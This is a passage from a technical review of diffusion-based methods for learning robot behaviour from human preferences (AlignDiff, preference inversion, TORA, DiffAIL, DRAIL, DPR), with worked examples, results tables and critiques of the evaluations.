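CAMP learns one best point for each task, so it can't serve two people who want the same task done differently. One person may want a walking robot to hurry, while another may want it to move more like a human. A single reward model fitted to both people's labels would average their preferences, and separate reward models would require training a new policy for each person. Two diffusion planners instead use one network for everyone and change only its condition. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes what a person wants with named attributes such as speed and stride length. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a short list of numbers fitted to that person's comparisons.

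### Rating named attributes

AlignDiff's annotators watch two clips of about three seconds each and mark which one shows more of each attribute, or that the two are equal. They don't say which clip is better. For Walker, a two-legged robot, the attributes are speed, torso height, stride length, preference for the left leg, and "humanness", or how much the robot moves like a person. Hopper's attributes are speed and jump height. For Humanoid, a three-dimensional human-like body, they are speed, head height and humanness.

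Dong and colleagues use these labels to train an attribute strength model $\zeta_\theta$, a Transformer that takes a whole trajectory and outputs one number per attribute. It needs the whole trajectory because some attributes, such as stride length, can't be measured from a single state. Like FTB's score model, it is a discriminative model of whole trajectories, but it has several outputs. Each attribute has its own Bradley-Terry formula, with the model's output for that attribute in place of the summed rewards, and the loss is the sum of the attributes' cross-entropies. Dong and colleagues average three such models and rescale each output so that its lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

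A strength is therefore a position within the recorded behaviour, with no physical unit, and intermediate values can produce unexpected behaviour. When Dong and colleagues requested a humanness of 0.5, Walker relied on one leg, like a person with an injury. At 0.1, Humanoid collapsed and convulsed. The attributes also overlap, because annotators were told to count falling or shaking as both a weaker stride and weaker humanness. A request for short strides may partly be a request for instability.

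The strength model then labels every segment of the large unlabelled dataset, and the planner trains on the result with the usual denoising loss. The planner is conditioned on the strengths $v$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 for each attribute the user specifies and 0 for each one left free. Training uses random masks, so one network learns to handle any subset of attributes. A mask of all zeros gives the unconditional prediction used in classifier-free guidance.

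AlignDiff divides each attribute's strength into 100 levels and learns a separate vector for every level of every attribute. The mask then multiplies the vector by 0 if the attribute is free. Setting the strength itself to 0 would be simpler, but it would make a free attribute indistinguishable from one requested to be "as weak as possible". When Dong and colleagues used the simpler scheme, the score for matching requests on Walker fell from 0.621 to 0.544.

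### From an instruction to an action

Suppose Walker has a target speed of 0.8 and a target humanness of 0.9, but no targets for torso height, stride or leg preference. The user types "Please move faster".

1. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, finds the most similar instruction in a stored collection. Its entry has the meaning "increase speed". The rule for an increase moves the target halfway to 1, so speed becomes $(0.8+1)/2=0.9$. A decrease would halve it.
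2. The planner receives strengths of 0.9 for speed and humanness, and a mask that hides the other three attributes.
3. Starting from several samples of random noise, the planner generates several candidate plans, each fixed to begin at the robot's current state. Training used 200 noising steps, but a faster sampler covers them in ten. The guidance strength is $\omega=2.5$, which Dong and colleagues report as 1.5 because they use the other convention.
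4. The strength model scores every plan $\tau$, and AlignDiff picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the request, $\|(v-\zeta_\theta(\tau))\circ m\|^2$, where $\circ$ multiplies the entries one by one. (The paper's text calls for maximising this distance, but its algorithm minimises it, as it should.)
5. The robot takes the first action of the chosen plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.

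With three candidates, the choice in step 4 might look like this:

| Plan | Speed | Stride | Humanness | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.0040 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0101 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.0400 |

AlignDiff picks plan A. The strides differ widely but have no effect on the choice, because the user left stride free.

AlignDiff uses the same attribute strength model to label the planner's training data and to choose among the planner's plans, so the selection step can't correct labelling mistakes. If the model rates a forward stumble as fast walking, the planner learns to stumble when the user requests speed, and the selection step then favours the stumbles. The diffusion model replaces the policy that would normally be trained on a reward, but AlignDiff still needs a separate model to learn from human preference labels.

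### How well does the behaviour match the request?

The recordings for Walker came from 32 reinforcement-learning policies and those for Humanoid from 40, all trained with randomly chosen target speeds and heights to vary the data. Hopper's came from existing policies. One hundred crowd workers supplied 4,000 labels for each robot. Dong and colleagues also trained a second version of everything on labels from a scripted teacher, which compared speeds and heights in the simulator but couldn't judge humanness. When three annotators labelled the same 100 pairs, all three agreed on humanness 72% of the time and on speed 84% of the time.

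All three baselines received the same strengths and masks from the same strength model. The first clones the recorded actions, and the second is a Transformer that predicts the next action from the history. The third trains TD3+BC on a per-step reward derived from the strength model. It is an improved version of Relative Behavioral Attributes, an earlier method that also used named attributes.

After each run, Dong and colleagues used the strength model to rate the robot's behaviour and measured the average distance between the ratings and the request. They then plotted the share of runs with an error at or below each threshold and reported the area under that curve, where higher is better.

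| Robot and labels | Cloning | Transformer | TD3+BC | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scripted | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.408 | 0.628 |
| Walker, scripted | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.621 |
| Humanoid, scripted | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.327 |
| Hopper, human | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Walker, human | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid, human | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |

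AlignDiff leads in every row, though only slightly on Humanoid with human labels. But this measure favours it, because the model that grades the behaviour also selects AlignDiff's plans, while the baselines have no selection step.

The human evaluation doesn't have this problem. Each method set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and evaluators tried to put the three shuffled clips in order. Across 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people, the percentages of correct answers were:

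| Robot and labels | Best baseline | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scripted | 81 | 85 |
| Walker, scripted | 49 | 70 |
| Humanoid, scripted | 20 | 66 |
| Hopper, human | 33 | 95 |
| Walker, human | 59 | 94 |
| Humanoid, human | 28 | 66 |

This is much better evidence that AlignDiff works. For humanness alone, evaluators put three widely spaced levels in the right order 93% of the time on Walker and 73% on Humanoid, compared with 64% and 28% for the best baselines. Some baselines scored close to zero, well below the one in six expected from guessing the order, probably because evaluators could answer "none" when they couldn't tell. Sorting these levels is still an easier test than matching an exact strength.

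Human labels gave clearer differences than scripted labels on Hopper and Walker, even though a script measures speed and height exactly. On Humanoid, human labels made no difference.

### Switching between behaviours and covering the data

To test switching, Dong and colleagues ran Walker for 800 steps and changed the target speed and torso height every 200 steps. AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and accurately, while the baselines adjusted in the right direction but missed the targets. Stronger guidance made the robot switch faster, but it could also produce plans the robot couldn't carry out.

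A person steered Walker across gaps and around obstacles by adjusting its speed, torso height and stride, although the planner had trained only on ordinary locomotion. Because the person did the high-level planning, the test is better evidence that the planner responds to adjustments than that it can solve new tasks.

To test covering, Dong and colleagues compared the requested strengths with the speeds and torso heights that Walker reached. AlignDiff covered the range found in the data and filled some gaps between recorded behaviours, which is evidence of interpolation.

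AlignDiff is sensitive to bad data. When random trajectories made up 20% of the Walker data, its matching score fell from 0.634 to 0.559, and at 50% it fell to 0.384. AlignDiff still led at 50%, but its margin over TD3+BC had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.08.

On Hopper with scripted labels, AlignDiff's score barely fell when the number of labels was cut from 10,000 to 2,000 (0.628 to 0.621), but it dropped to 0.526 with 500. Dong and colleagues did not retrain the baselines with fewer labels, so these figures can't show whether AlignDiff needs fewer labels than the baselines do. Some attributes also need more labels than others. Cutting the human training labels for Walker from 3,200 to 800 left the strength model's accuracy on speed at about 92%, but lowered its accuracy on humanness, the attribute that most needs people's judgement, from 88% to 79%.

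AlignDiff plans slowly, taking 0.286 seconds per action with ten denoising steps. The clips shown to annotators ran at 30 steps per second, which would allow about 0.03 seconds per action. Dong and colleagues report that using five denoising steps halves the time and barely lowers Walker's score, from 0.628 to 0.621. However, these two scores and their standard deviations exactly match the main results for Hopper and Walker, respectively, so the comparison may have mixed up the two robots.

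### Does selecting among plans help?

None of AlignDiff's ablations removes the selection step, so its contribution is unknown. The best evidence on selection comes from planners trained with true rewards. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on D4RL's maze and kitchen tasks. Their preferred design generates several plans without guiding them towards high returns, then picks the best one using a critic trained to predict returns. They found that this can work better than guided sampling.

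One likely reason is that an unguided plan is an ordinary sample of the recorded behaviour, whereas guidance changes every denoising step and can push a plan towards movements the robot can't perform. Dong and colleagues saw this with strong guidance.

Selection alone would work poorly for AlignDiff because its users request particular attribute strengths, not simply the highest return. If strengths were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, an unguided plan would fall within 0.1 of a middling target on every attribute 20% of the time for one attribute, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five. AlignDiff therefore needs conditioning to bring plans close to the request, and selection can then correct small errors. Generating more candidates takes more computation and also makes it more likely that the strength model will wrongly rate one of them as a perfect match.

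### Fitting an embedding to one person

Ng and colleagues' method guides a planner with a preference latent embedding, a list of numbers (16 in the main experiments) that specifies what kind of movement to generate. It uses no attribute names or strength model. The planner first learns what the numbers mean from data without labels or rewards.

For each training segment $\tau$, a small network $f$ reads the full trajectory $\tau_{\text{full}}$ that contains it, with a fixed mask to stop $f$ from simply copying the segment. It transforms each step, averages the results over time and squeezes them into the range 0 to 1. The output is the embedding, and the planner learns to denoise the segment with its help:

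$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,f(\tau_{\text{full}}),k)\|^2\big].$$

The embedding helps the planner only if it captures something the segment shares with the rest of the trajectory, such as gait or pace, so similar trajectories tend to get similar embeddings. When Ng and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the medium-expert datasets in two dimensions, trajectories with low, medium and high returns formed separate clusters, even though training used no returns.

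To adapt the planner to a person, Ng and colleagues freeze the network and create two new embeddings with random values. One, $z^+$, is for the preferred segments, and the other, $z^-$, is for the rejected ones. Over 5,000 updates, gradient descent adjusts only these 32 numbers to reduce the denoising error:

$$\mathcal{L}(z^+,z^-)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k^+,z^+,k)\|^2+\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k^-,z^-,k)\|^2\big].$$

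The error is low when an embedding describes the segment well, so the fitted $z^+$ is the embedding that best helps the frozen network reconstruct what the person liked. Ng and colleagues call this preference inversion, after a technique in image generation that finds the embedding for a given picture.

Generation starts from the prediction for $z^+$ and moves it slightly away from the prediction for $z^-$:

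$$\dot\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,z^+,k)+u\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,z^+,k)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k,z^-,k)\big).$$

The result serves as the conditional prediction in ordinary classifier-free guidance. The best value of $u$ was only 0.02. If the two predictions for some coordinate are 0.5 and 0.3, this changes the first to 0.504. Using the rejected segments this way improved scores by 1% to 3%, with the larger gain when there were few comparisons.

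Preference inversion's fitting procedure discards the information about which loser each winner was compared with. The first term of the loss contains only winners and the second only losers, so shuffling the losers among the pairs would not change the loss. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. A Bradley-Terry model can infer the order A, B, C. Preference inversion uses B once as a good example and once as a bad one, so it doesn't learn that B ranks between A and C. Like PFM, it also targets the typical winner instead of the best behaviour.

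### Results with 10 to 100 comparisons

Ng and colleagues tested the method on the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. A scripted teacher labelled 10, 25, 50 or 100 random pairs. The baselines included fully fine-tuning a pretrained Diffuser with DPO, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Another baseline used a Bradley-Terry reward model to guide Diffuser's sampling. Preference Transformer trained its policy from scratch.

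Preference inversion did best overall, and its advantage over full fine-tuning and the other baselines grew as the number of comparisons fell. This advantage was clearest on the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2D. Preference inversion improved on the unadapted Diffuser with only ten comparisons, while the baselines other than Preference Transformer generally needed more than 50 and often made the planner worse with fewer. Fifty comparisons were enough for preference inversion on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 100. Ng and colleagues plot the scores without printing them, so the exact differences are hard to state.

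Preference inversion was also more stable than fine-tuning. Every method peaked at around 5,000 updates. The fine-tuned models then declined steadily, and rapidly after 30,000, while preference inversion lost little performance. Preference inversion keeps the network frozen, so a few misleading comparisons can produce a bad embedding but can't damage what the planner has learned about how the robot moves.

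Preference inversion started from a planner pretrained with embeddings, while full fine-tuning and LoRA started from a Diffuser without them. Part of preference inversion's advantage may therefore come from the better starting model rather than from fitting an embedding. Fine-tuning the embedding-based planner with DPO would separate the two effects, as would running it with an arbitrary embedding and no labels.

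Ng and colleagues also tested preference inversion with real people. They pretrained a planner on 750 high-reward Walker2D episodes in which the walker moved in different ways. Three users each labelled 100 pairs and described in writing the movement they wanted, which for one user was "Gentle hopping with moderately fast strides". The users then chose which method's trajectories best matched their descriptions, and preference inversion won the large majority of votes against the two strongest baselines. This is a more relevant test of personalisation than recovering a hidden reward, but three users are too few to establish how often the method would work.

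Embedding size made little difference in the scripted tests, where anything from 2 to 32 numbers did well. But a scripted teacher has only one criterion, so two numbers may be enough for its preferences and still too few for a person's.

### Named attributes or a private embedding?

One user in Ng and colleagues' work wanted the robot's back leg to swing up high and its body to lean forward. None of AlignDiff's five Walker attributes describes this. Adding an attribute for it would mean collecting new labels, retraining the strength model, relabelling the dataset and retraining the planner. With a latent embedding, the user only has to recognise the right movement when it appears.

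But nobody can tell what the embedding encodes by looking at it. If a user's favourite clips happened to be fast as well as upright, the embedding may encode both, and the user can't remove the speed without labelling more pairs. AlignDiff's users can see that the target speed is 0.9 and lower it without changing the other targets. They can also leave an attribute unspecified, whereas an embedding always specifies the whole style of movement.

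The recorded data limits both methods. An embedding can select or blend movements that the frozen network learned in pretraining, but if the recordings contain nothing like gentle hopping, no 16-number embedding is likely to produce it. AlignDiff can fill gaps between recorded behaviours, but its scale ends at the strongest example in the data.

AlignDiff needs 4,000 labels per robot, each covering several attributes, before anyone can use it, but it then needs no comparisons from new users. The latent embedding method needs no shared labels but up to 100 from each user, or up to 4,000 for 40 users. It is also a more direct test of whether diffusion can replace a reward model, because it learns from preferences only through the denoising error.

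### Mixing planners and mixing rewards

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lets users set a weight for each of several named objectives. It pretrains one planner, then uses DPO on labelled pairs to fine-tune a separate copy for each objective. At run time, it adds the copies' noise predictions in proportion to the user's weights, $\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_{\theta_i}$. A new objective requires only one new copy, whereas AlignDiff would need to retrain its planner, but each denoising step then runs another network. Weights also give users less control than target strengths, because a user can give speed half the weight but can't directly request half the top speed.

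Li and colleagues derive the weighted sum for clean trajectories, but the sampler applies it to noisy ones. There it is only an approximation, because combining distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first. It still works well in practice. On Walker2D's expert data, TORA reached a hypervolume of 5.16 million, which they describe as similar to MODULI's, although MODULI was trained with preference weights. TORA's labels came from true rewards, so the experiment didn't test human comparisons.

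*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) personalises behaviour without diffusion and needs only a few comparisons from each new user. It starts with comparisons from many anonymous people. It represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few questions then set the weights on those directions, which gives a personal reward function. Unlike preference inversion, this method learns from what other people wanted, so a new user's answers only have to place that user among known kinds of preference. However, each user then needs a policy trained by reinforcement learning, while a diffusion planner can use a new embedding immediately. *Drive As You Like* (2025) takes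 a third approach, fine-tuning a driving planner to give it several distinct styles.

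## How can a diffusion model score behaviour?

Ng and colleagues use the denoising error to find the embedding that best fits a person's favourite clips. The same error can also score behaviour directly. A diffusion model trained on good behaviour removes noise more accurately from similar behaviour than from other behaviour, so a low error can be treated as a high reward. Pang and colleagues apply this idea to preference labels in DPR (Diffusion Preference-based Reward). They later retitled the paper "Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward". DPR replaces only the reward network in the usual offline pipeline.

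### Why familiar behaviour has a low error

Suppose every training example is the number 0. A noised example is then nothing but scaled noise, $x_k=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$, and the best network recovers the noise by dividing by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$. If the same network receives a noised version of some other number $x_0$, it counts the remaining signal as noise, and its denoising error is

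$$\frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0^2 .$$

With signal and noise in equal parts ($\bar\alpha_k=0.5$), the error is 0.09 for $x_0=0.3$ and 2.25 for $x_0=1.5$. Both errors are nine times larger at $\bar\alpha_k=0.9$ and nine times smaller at $\bar\alpha_k=0.1$. Light noise therefore separates similar points better than heavy noise, which separates only distant ones.

If the training numbers instead follow a standard Gaussian, the best possible network has an error of 0.25 at $x_0=0$, 0.5 at $x_0=1$ and 2.5 at $x_0=3$, again with equal parts signal and noise. An error of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the errors for other behaviour to compare it with.

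The link also holds for complicated data. *DiffAIL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives the denoising loss from a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to a data point. Computing the exact log-probability takes a lot of computation, but the average denoising error approximates the bound and can be computed without generating samples. The approximation is loose, partly because the usual training loss drops the weights that the bound puts on different noise levels.

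A diffusion model trained on all the recordings would assign the highest probability, and therefore the highest reward, to whatever the robot did most often, whether or not it was good. Separating good behaviour from bad requires other information, which the first methods of this kind took from expert demonstrations.

### Diffusion discriminators in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns a reward for steps that the discriminator classes as the expert's. The two train in turn. For a given policy, the ideal discriminator outputs

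$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce the step. A step three times as common in the expert's behaviour gets 0.75.

DiffAIL, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the discriminator from a diffusion model of state-action pairs. If $\ell_k(s,a)$ is the denoising error at noise level $k$, the discriminator's output is $\exp(-\ell_k)$, which is close to 1 for a small error and close to 0 for a large one. Training lowers the error on the expert's steps and raises it on the policy's. The reward averages over $K$ noise levels:

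$$r(s,a)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\big(1-e^{-\ell_k(s,a)}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues compared DiffAIL with a version of GAIL that reuses old experience. The returns below are the best reached during training from one 1,000-step demonstration. The last two columns give the share of 36,000 unused expert steps that received an output of at least 0.5 from discriminators trained on four demonstrations.

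| Task | Expert's return | GAIL's return | DiffAIL's return | Expert steps recognised, GAIL | Expert steps recognised, DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,916 | 3,382 | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,383 | 5,362 | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| Walker2D | 6,717 | 1,943 | 6,292 | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4,530 | 5,143 | 81.7% | 98.8% |

The returns are good evidence for DiffAIL's reward. The recognition test is weaker evidence because it contains only expert steps, so a discriminator that gave every step 0.9 would score 100%. Wang and colleagues also report that the total reward from DiffAIL's discriminator correlated closely with the true return, at 0.97 or higher on all four tasks, while GAIL's correlations ranged from −0.89 to 0.97. But a discriminator changes as the policy improves, so these correlations compare rewards from different stages of training. A low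 correlation therefore doesn't prove that the reward was misleading at any given moment.

The later *SD2AIL* (2025) keeps the exponential score but averages the outputs over noise levels before taking the logarithm, whereas DiffAIL takes the logarithm first. With errors of 0.1 and 2 at two noise levels, DiffAIL's formula gives a reward of 1.25 and SD2AIL's gives 0.73, because a very low error at one level can dominate DiffAIL's result.

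Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced DRAIL, which gives the diffusion model a label as a condition. The model denoises each step once under the label "expert" and once under the label "agent", and the discriminator compares the two errors:

$$D(s,a)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\ell^{\text{agent}}(s,a)-\ell^{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big).$$

A step no longer gets a low score just because it is hard to denoise under both labels. Lai and colleagues report that DRAIL needs less expert data than the other methods they tested. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to robots that walk and handle objects, and describes it as less prone to overfitting the demonstrations than a conventional discriminator. Flow matching can be used for the same purpose, as in *FM-IRL* (2025) and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy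 Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026).

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, explain that the discriminator has to keep learning because a policy can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that have a low denoising error but look nothing like the expert's. Training the model on the policy's own steps raises the error on those states. They also keep an ordinary denoising loss on the expert's data alongside the classification loss, so that the error on that data continues to approximate the probability bound. When they added a denoising loss on the policy's data as well, training became unstable.

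Other methods derive rewards from a generative model without preferences or a discriminator. Huang and colleagues list rewards based on a model's log-likelihood, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the entropy of the model's predictions. In related work on offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, 2026) uses diffusion models to detect behaviour outside the recorded data.

### From pairs of segments to single steps

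Pang, who also worked on DiffAIL, applied its score and its reward formula to preferences. Steps from preferred segments replace the expert's steps, and steps from rejected segments replace the policy's. Both sets stay fixed throughout training, so there is no adversary.

Preference labels apply to whole segments, so the natural objective is to classify segments. If $D_\theta(\sigma)$ is the score of a segment, training would maximise

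$$\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)}\big[\log D_\theta(\sigma^+)+\log\big(1-D_\theta(\sigma^-)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the rejected one. To get from segments to steps, let a segment's score be the average score of its $H$ steps. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applied to both terms, it gives a lower bound that contains only single steps:

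$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log D_\theta(s_t^+,a_t^+)+\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\big(1-D_\theta(s_t^-,a_t^-)\big)\Big].$$

DPR maximises this bound with $D_\theta(s,a)=\exp(-\ell_\theta(s,a))$. Since $\log D_\theta=-\ell_\theta$, maximising the first sum minimises the usual denoising loss on steps from preferred segments. Maximising the second sum raises the error on steps from rejected segments. This effect is strong when the error is small and weak when it is large, with a slope of 9.5 at an error of 0.1 and 0.16 at an error of 2. The second sum also can't rise above zero, so DPR avoids the runaway loss that affects the simplified flow version of DPO.

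After training, the reward is $r(s,a)=-\log(1-D_\theta(s,a))$:

| Denoising error | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The formula has no setting for scale, so the score depends on whether the squared errors are averaged or summed. A HalfCheetah step consists of 23 numbers, 17 for the state and six for the action. If the average squared error per number is 0.1, averaging gives a score of 0.90. Summing, as the squared norm in the definition implies, gives an error of 2.3 and a score of 0.10 for the same predictions. Huang and colleagues include an adjustable factor in their discriminator to set the scale.

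### The conditional version

Conditional DPR (C-DPR) uses DRAIL's construction, with "preferred" and "rejected" as the two conditions. If the denoising errors under these conditions are $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$, the score is

$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{e^{-\ell^+(s,a)}}{e^{-\ell^+(s,a)}+e^{-\ell^-(s,a)}}=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\ell^-(s,a)-\ell^+(s,a)\big).$$

The training objective and the reward formula stay the same. Suppose a step has an error of 0.5 under "preferred" and 1.5 under "rejected". The difference is 1, the probability that the step belongs to a preferred segment is 0.73, and the reward is $-\log(0.27)\approx1.31$. If the two errors are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the reward is 0.31.

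DPR and C-DPR share a loss, so they would learn the same rewards if their networks could produce any score for any step. The best score for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in preferred segments, just as the ideal discriminator in GAIL compares expert and policy frequencies. If a step appears in preferred segments $\rho$ times as often as in rejected ones, its reward is $\log(1+\rho)$. Any difference in performance between the two versions therefore comes from how their networks generalise from limited data, or from scores that one of them can't produce. For example, a plain denoiser has little freedom to score steps differently at heavy noise levels, where good and bad steps look almost alike.

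### Generative network, discriminative training

C-DPR is a discriminative classifier built from a conditional diffusion network. The network denoises each step under the labels "preferred" and "rejected", and C-DPR trains it so that the difference between the two errors predicts the correct label. The score is a logistic function of that difference. A purely generative classifier would instead train one conditional diffusion model to denoise preferred steps under "preferred" and rejected steps under "rejected", and would compare the two errors only after training, using them in place of log-probabilities.

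C-DPR's loss does not keep either error low. Errors of 10.5 and 11.5 give the same probability, 0.73, as errors of 0.5 and 1.5. A trained C-DPR network could therefore classify steps well and still be useless for generating behaviour. The extra denoising loss in Huang and colleagues' method prevents this for expert data, but C-DPR has no such loss.

DPR lies between the two types. Half of its objective is a true denoising loss on preferred steps, but the other half trains the network to denoise rejected steps poorly, which no generative model of the data would be trained to do.

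C-DPR trains as a discriminative model, so Grandvalet and Bengio's finding that discriminative models usually beat classifiers derived from generative ones is not an objection to it. But the best argument for diffusion, that it can learn from unlabelled trajectories, doesn't apply either, because every term in both objectives comes from a labelled pair. Unlabelled data is used only after training, when the model assigns rewards to it, as in the usual pipeline.

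### Every step of a winner counts as good

In imitation learning, each step has a known class because either the expert or the policy produced it. A preference label describes a whole segment, but the bound applies it to every step, so a stumble halfway through a preferred segment counts as good and a clean start to a rejected one counts as bad. Pang and colleagues set out to get better rewards for single steps from labels on whole trajectories, but this objective does not address the credit-assignment problem of working out which steps led to the preference.

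The assumption enters with Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only when every step in a segment has the same score, and the gap grows as the scores diverge. For example, if a preferred segment has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.1, the segment-level objective is $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$, the same as if both steps scored 0.5. The per-step bound is −1.20 for the first pair of scores and −0.69 for the second. Its gradient with respect to the score is also nine times as large for the step that scores 0.1 as for the one that scores 0.9, even though the viewer may have disliked the low-scoring step.

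With enough comparisons, some of these mistakes cancel. A step that appears equally often in winners and losers gets a middling reward, however many times each label was wrong. But counting appearances can't separate what a step contributes from the company it keeps. Suppose people compare 200 pairs of segments in which a robot arm tries to lift a cube, and the steps occur this often:

| Step | Winning segments with it | Losing segments with it | Ideal score | Reward |
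|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Grasp | 180 | 60 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Lift | 160 | 10 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| Jerk while lifting | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

In ten pairs, both segments lift the cube and the one with the jerk always loses, so people clearly dislike the jerk. It still gets a higher reward than reaching or grasping, because it can only happen during a lift and most segments with a lift win. A Bradley-Terry model instead compares the summed rewards of the two segments in each pair. In those ten pairs, the lift's reward appears in both sums and cancels, so the training loss falls only if the jerk's reward goes down.

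Pang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that dividing steps into two distributions may leave some deviation from the actual rewards. The harm depends on the data. If the behaviour in a recording is skilled or clumsy throughout, as it often is in runs by different locomotion policies, a segment's label is a reasonable guess for each of its steps. In a robot-arm task where success depends on one grasp, the label is a poor guess for most steps.

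### Noise levels and an online test

More noise levels improve the scorer up to a point. Pang and colleagues found that policies gradually improved as the number of levels increased, with 10 and 20 performing about equally well, and they chose 10 because it takes less computation. Wang and colleagues also chose 10 for DiffAIL after trying 2, 5, 10 and 20. With only two levels, training on Walker2D collapsed for some random seeds.

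Scoring takes much less computation than diffusion planning because it doesn't generate anything. Scoring a million recorded steps at ten noise levels takes ten million passes through a small network with four hidden layers of 128 units. C-DPR needs twice as many because it scores each step under two conditions. Scoring happens once, before policy training, and the finished policy doesn't use the diffusion model.

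Offline training also limits the exploitation that Huang and colleagues warn about. DPR scores only recorded steps, so the policy can't find unusual states with a low denoising error, although it can still learn from recorded steps that the model scores too highly. Online training removes this protection because the policy collects new experience. Pang and colleagues also tested their rewards online, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the experience that the current policy collects. The results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence for or against diffusion rewards in that setting.

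### Why might it beat a Bradley-Terry model?

C-DPR averaged 79.3 on the locomotion datasets with human labels and IQL, against 72.7 for an MLP reward model, even though its per-step objective looks worse in principle than the Bradley-Terry loss. Pang and colleagues write that the reason is unclear. DPR and C-DPR change the labels, the network and the reward formula at once, and any of these could be responsible.

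C-DPR's performance may be due to its per-step labels rather than its diffusion network. A pair of 100-step segments gives the Bradley-Terry loss one training example but gives the per-step loss 200. Neighbouring steps are alike, so the increase in information is much smaller, but the simpler target may still make training more stable. One could test this by training an ordinary MLP to classify single steps with the same labels and converting its output into a reward with the same formula. If it matched C-DPR, the diffusion network would be unnecessary. Pang and colleagues' MLP and Transformer baselines both use the Bradley-Terry loss, so comparing them with C-DPR doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the network.

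Huang and colleagues suggest that the diffusion network itself may help because it is harder to overfit. It has to predict a noise pattern as large as its input, while a conventional discriminator reduces the whole input to one number. Because the noise is random, the network also rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Training the per-step MLP on noised inputs, and averaging its output over several noise levels, would show how much of the benefit comes from noise alone. If resistance to overfitting is the explanation, C-DPR's accuracy on pairs not used in training should also fall less than the MLP's as labels become scarce.

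C-DPR's larger leads on Hopper and Walker2D may come from its reward formula rather than from better scoring. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so every additional step adds to the return. Hopper and Walker2D episodes end when the robot falls, so the policy earns more simply by staying upright. Wang and colleagues note a related bias in imitation learning, and Shin and colleagues found that Hopper policies could do well with constant rewards, which carry no information about quality. A fair test would make the MLP's rewards positive with the same kind of function, or shift both sets of rewards to the same average, before training the policy. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so a bonus for survival can't explain C-DPR's smaller lead there.

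Human judgement may also fit the Bradley-Terry model's unweighted sum poorly. Scripted labels fit it exactly, so if this explains the advantage, the advantage should shrink or disappear when the labels are scripted. With scripted labels and IQL, DPR still led the MLP by 79.0 to 73.3. But C-DPR's lead fell to about one point, so a poor fit could account for part of its advantage with human labels.

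Work on images offers another explanation. Zhang (2026) argues in *DRM* that a model able to generate high-quality images must already implicitly understand composition and fine detail, and that a reward model can use this understanding. *DRM* trains a small output network to turn a pretrained diffusion model's internal features into preference scores, and doesn't use the denoising error as the score. Pretraining can't explain DPR's results, because DPR's network learns only from labelled pairs. But *DRM*'s approach suggests pretraining the diffusion model on all the recorded trajectories, including the unlabelled ones, then training it on the preference labels and comparing it with the same network trained on the labels alone.

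## Can a diffusion policy be fine-tuned directly on comparisons?

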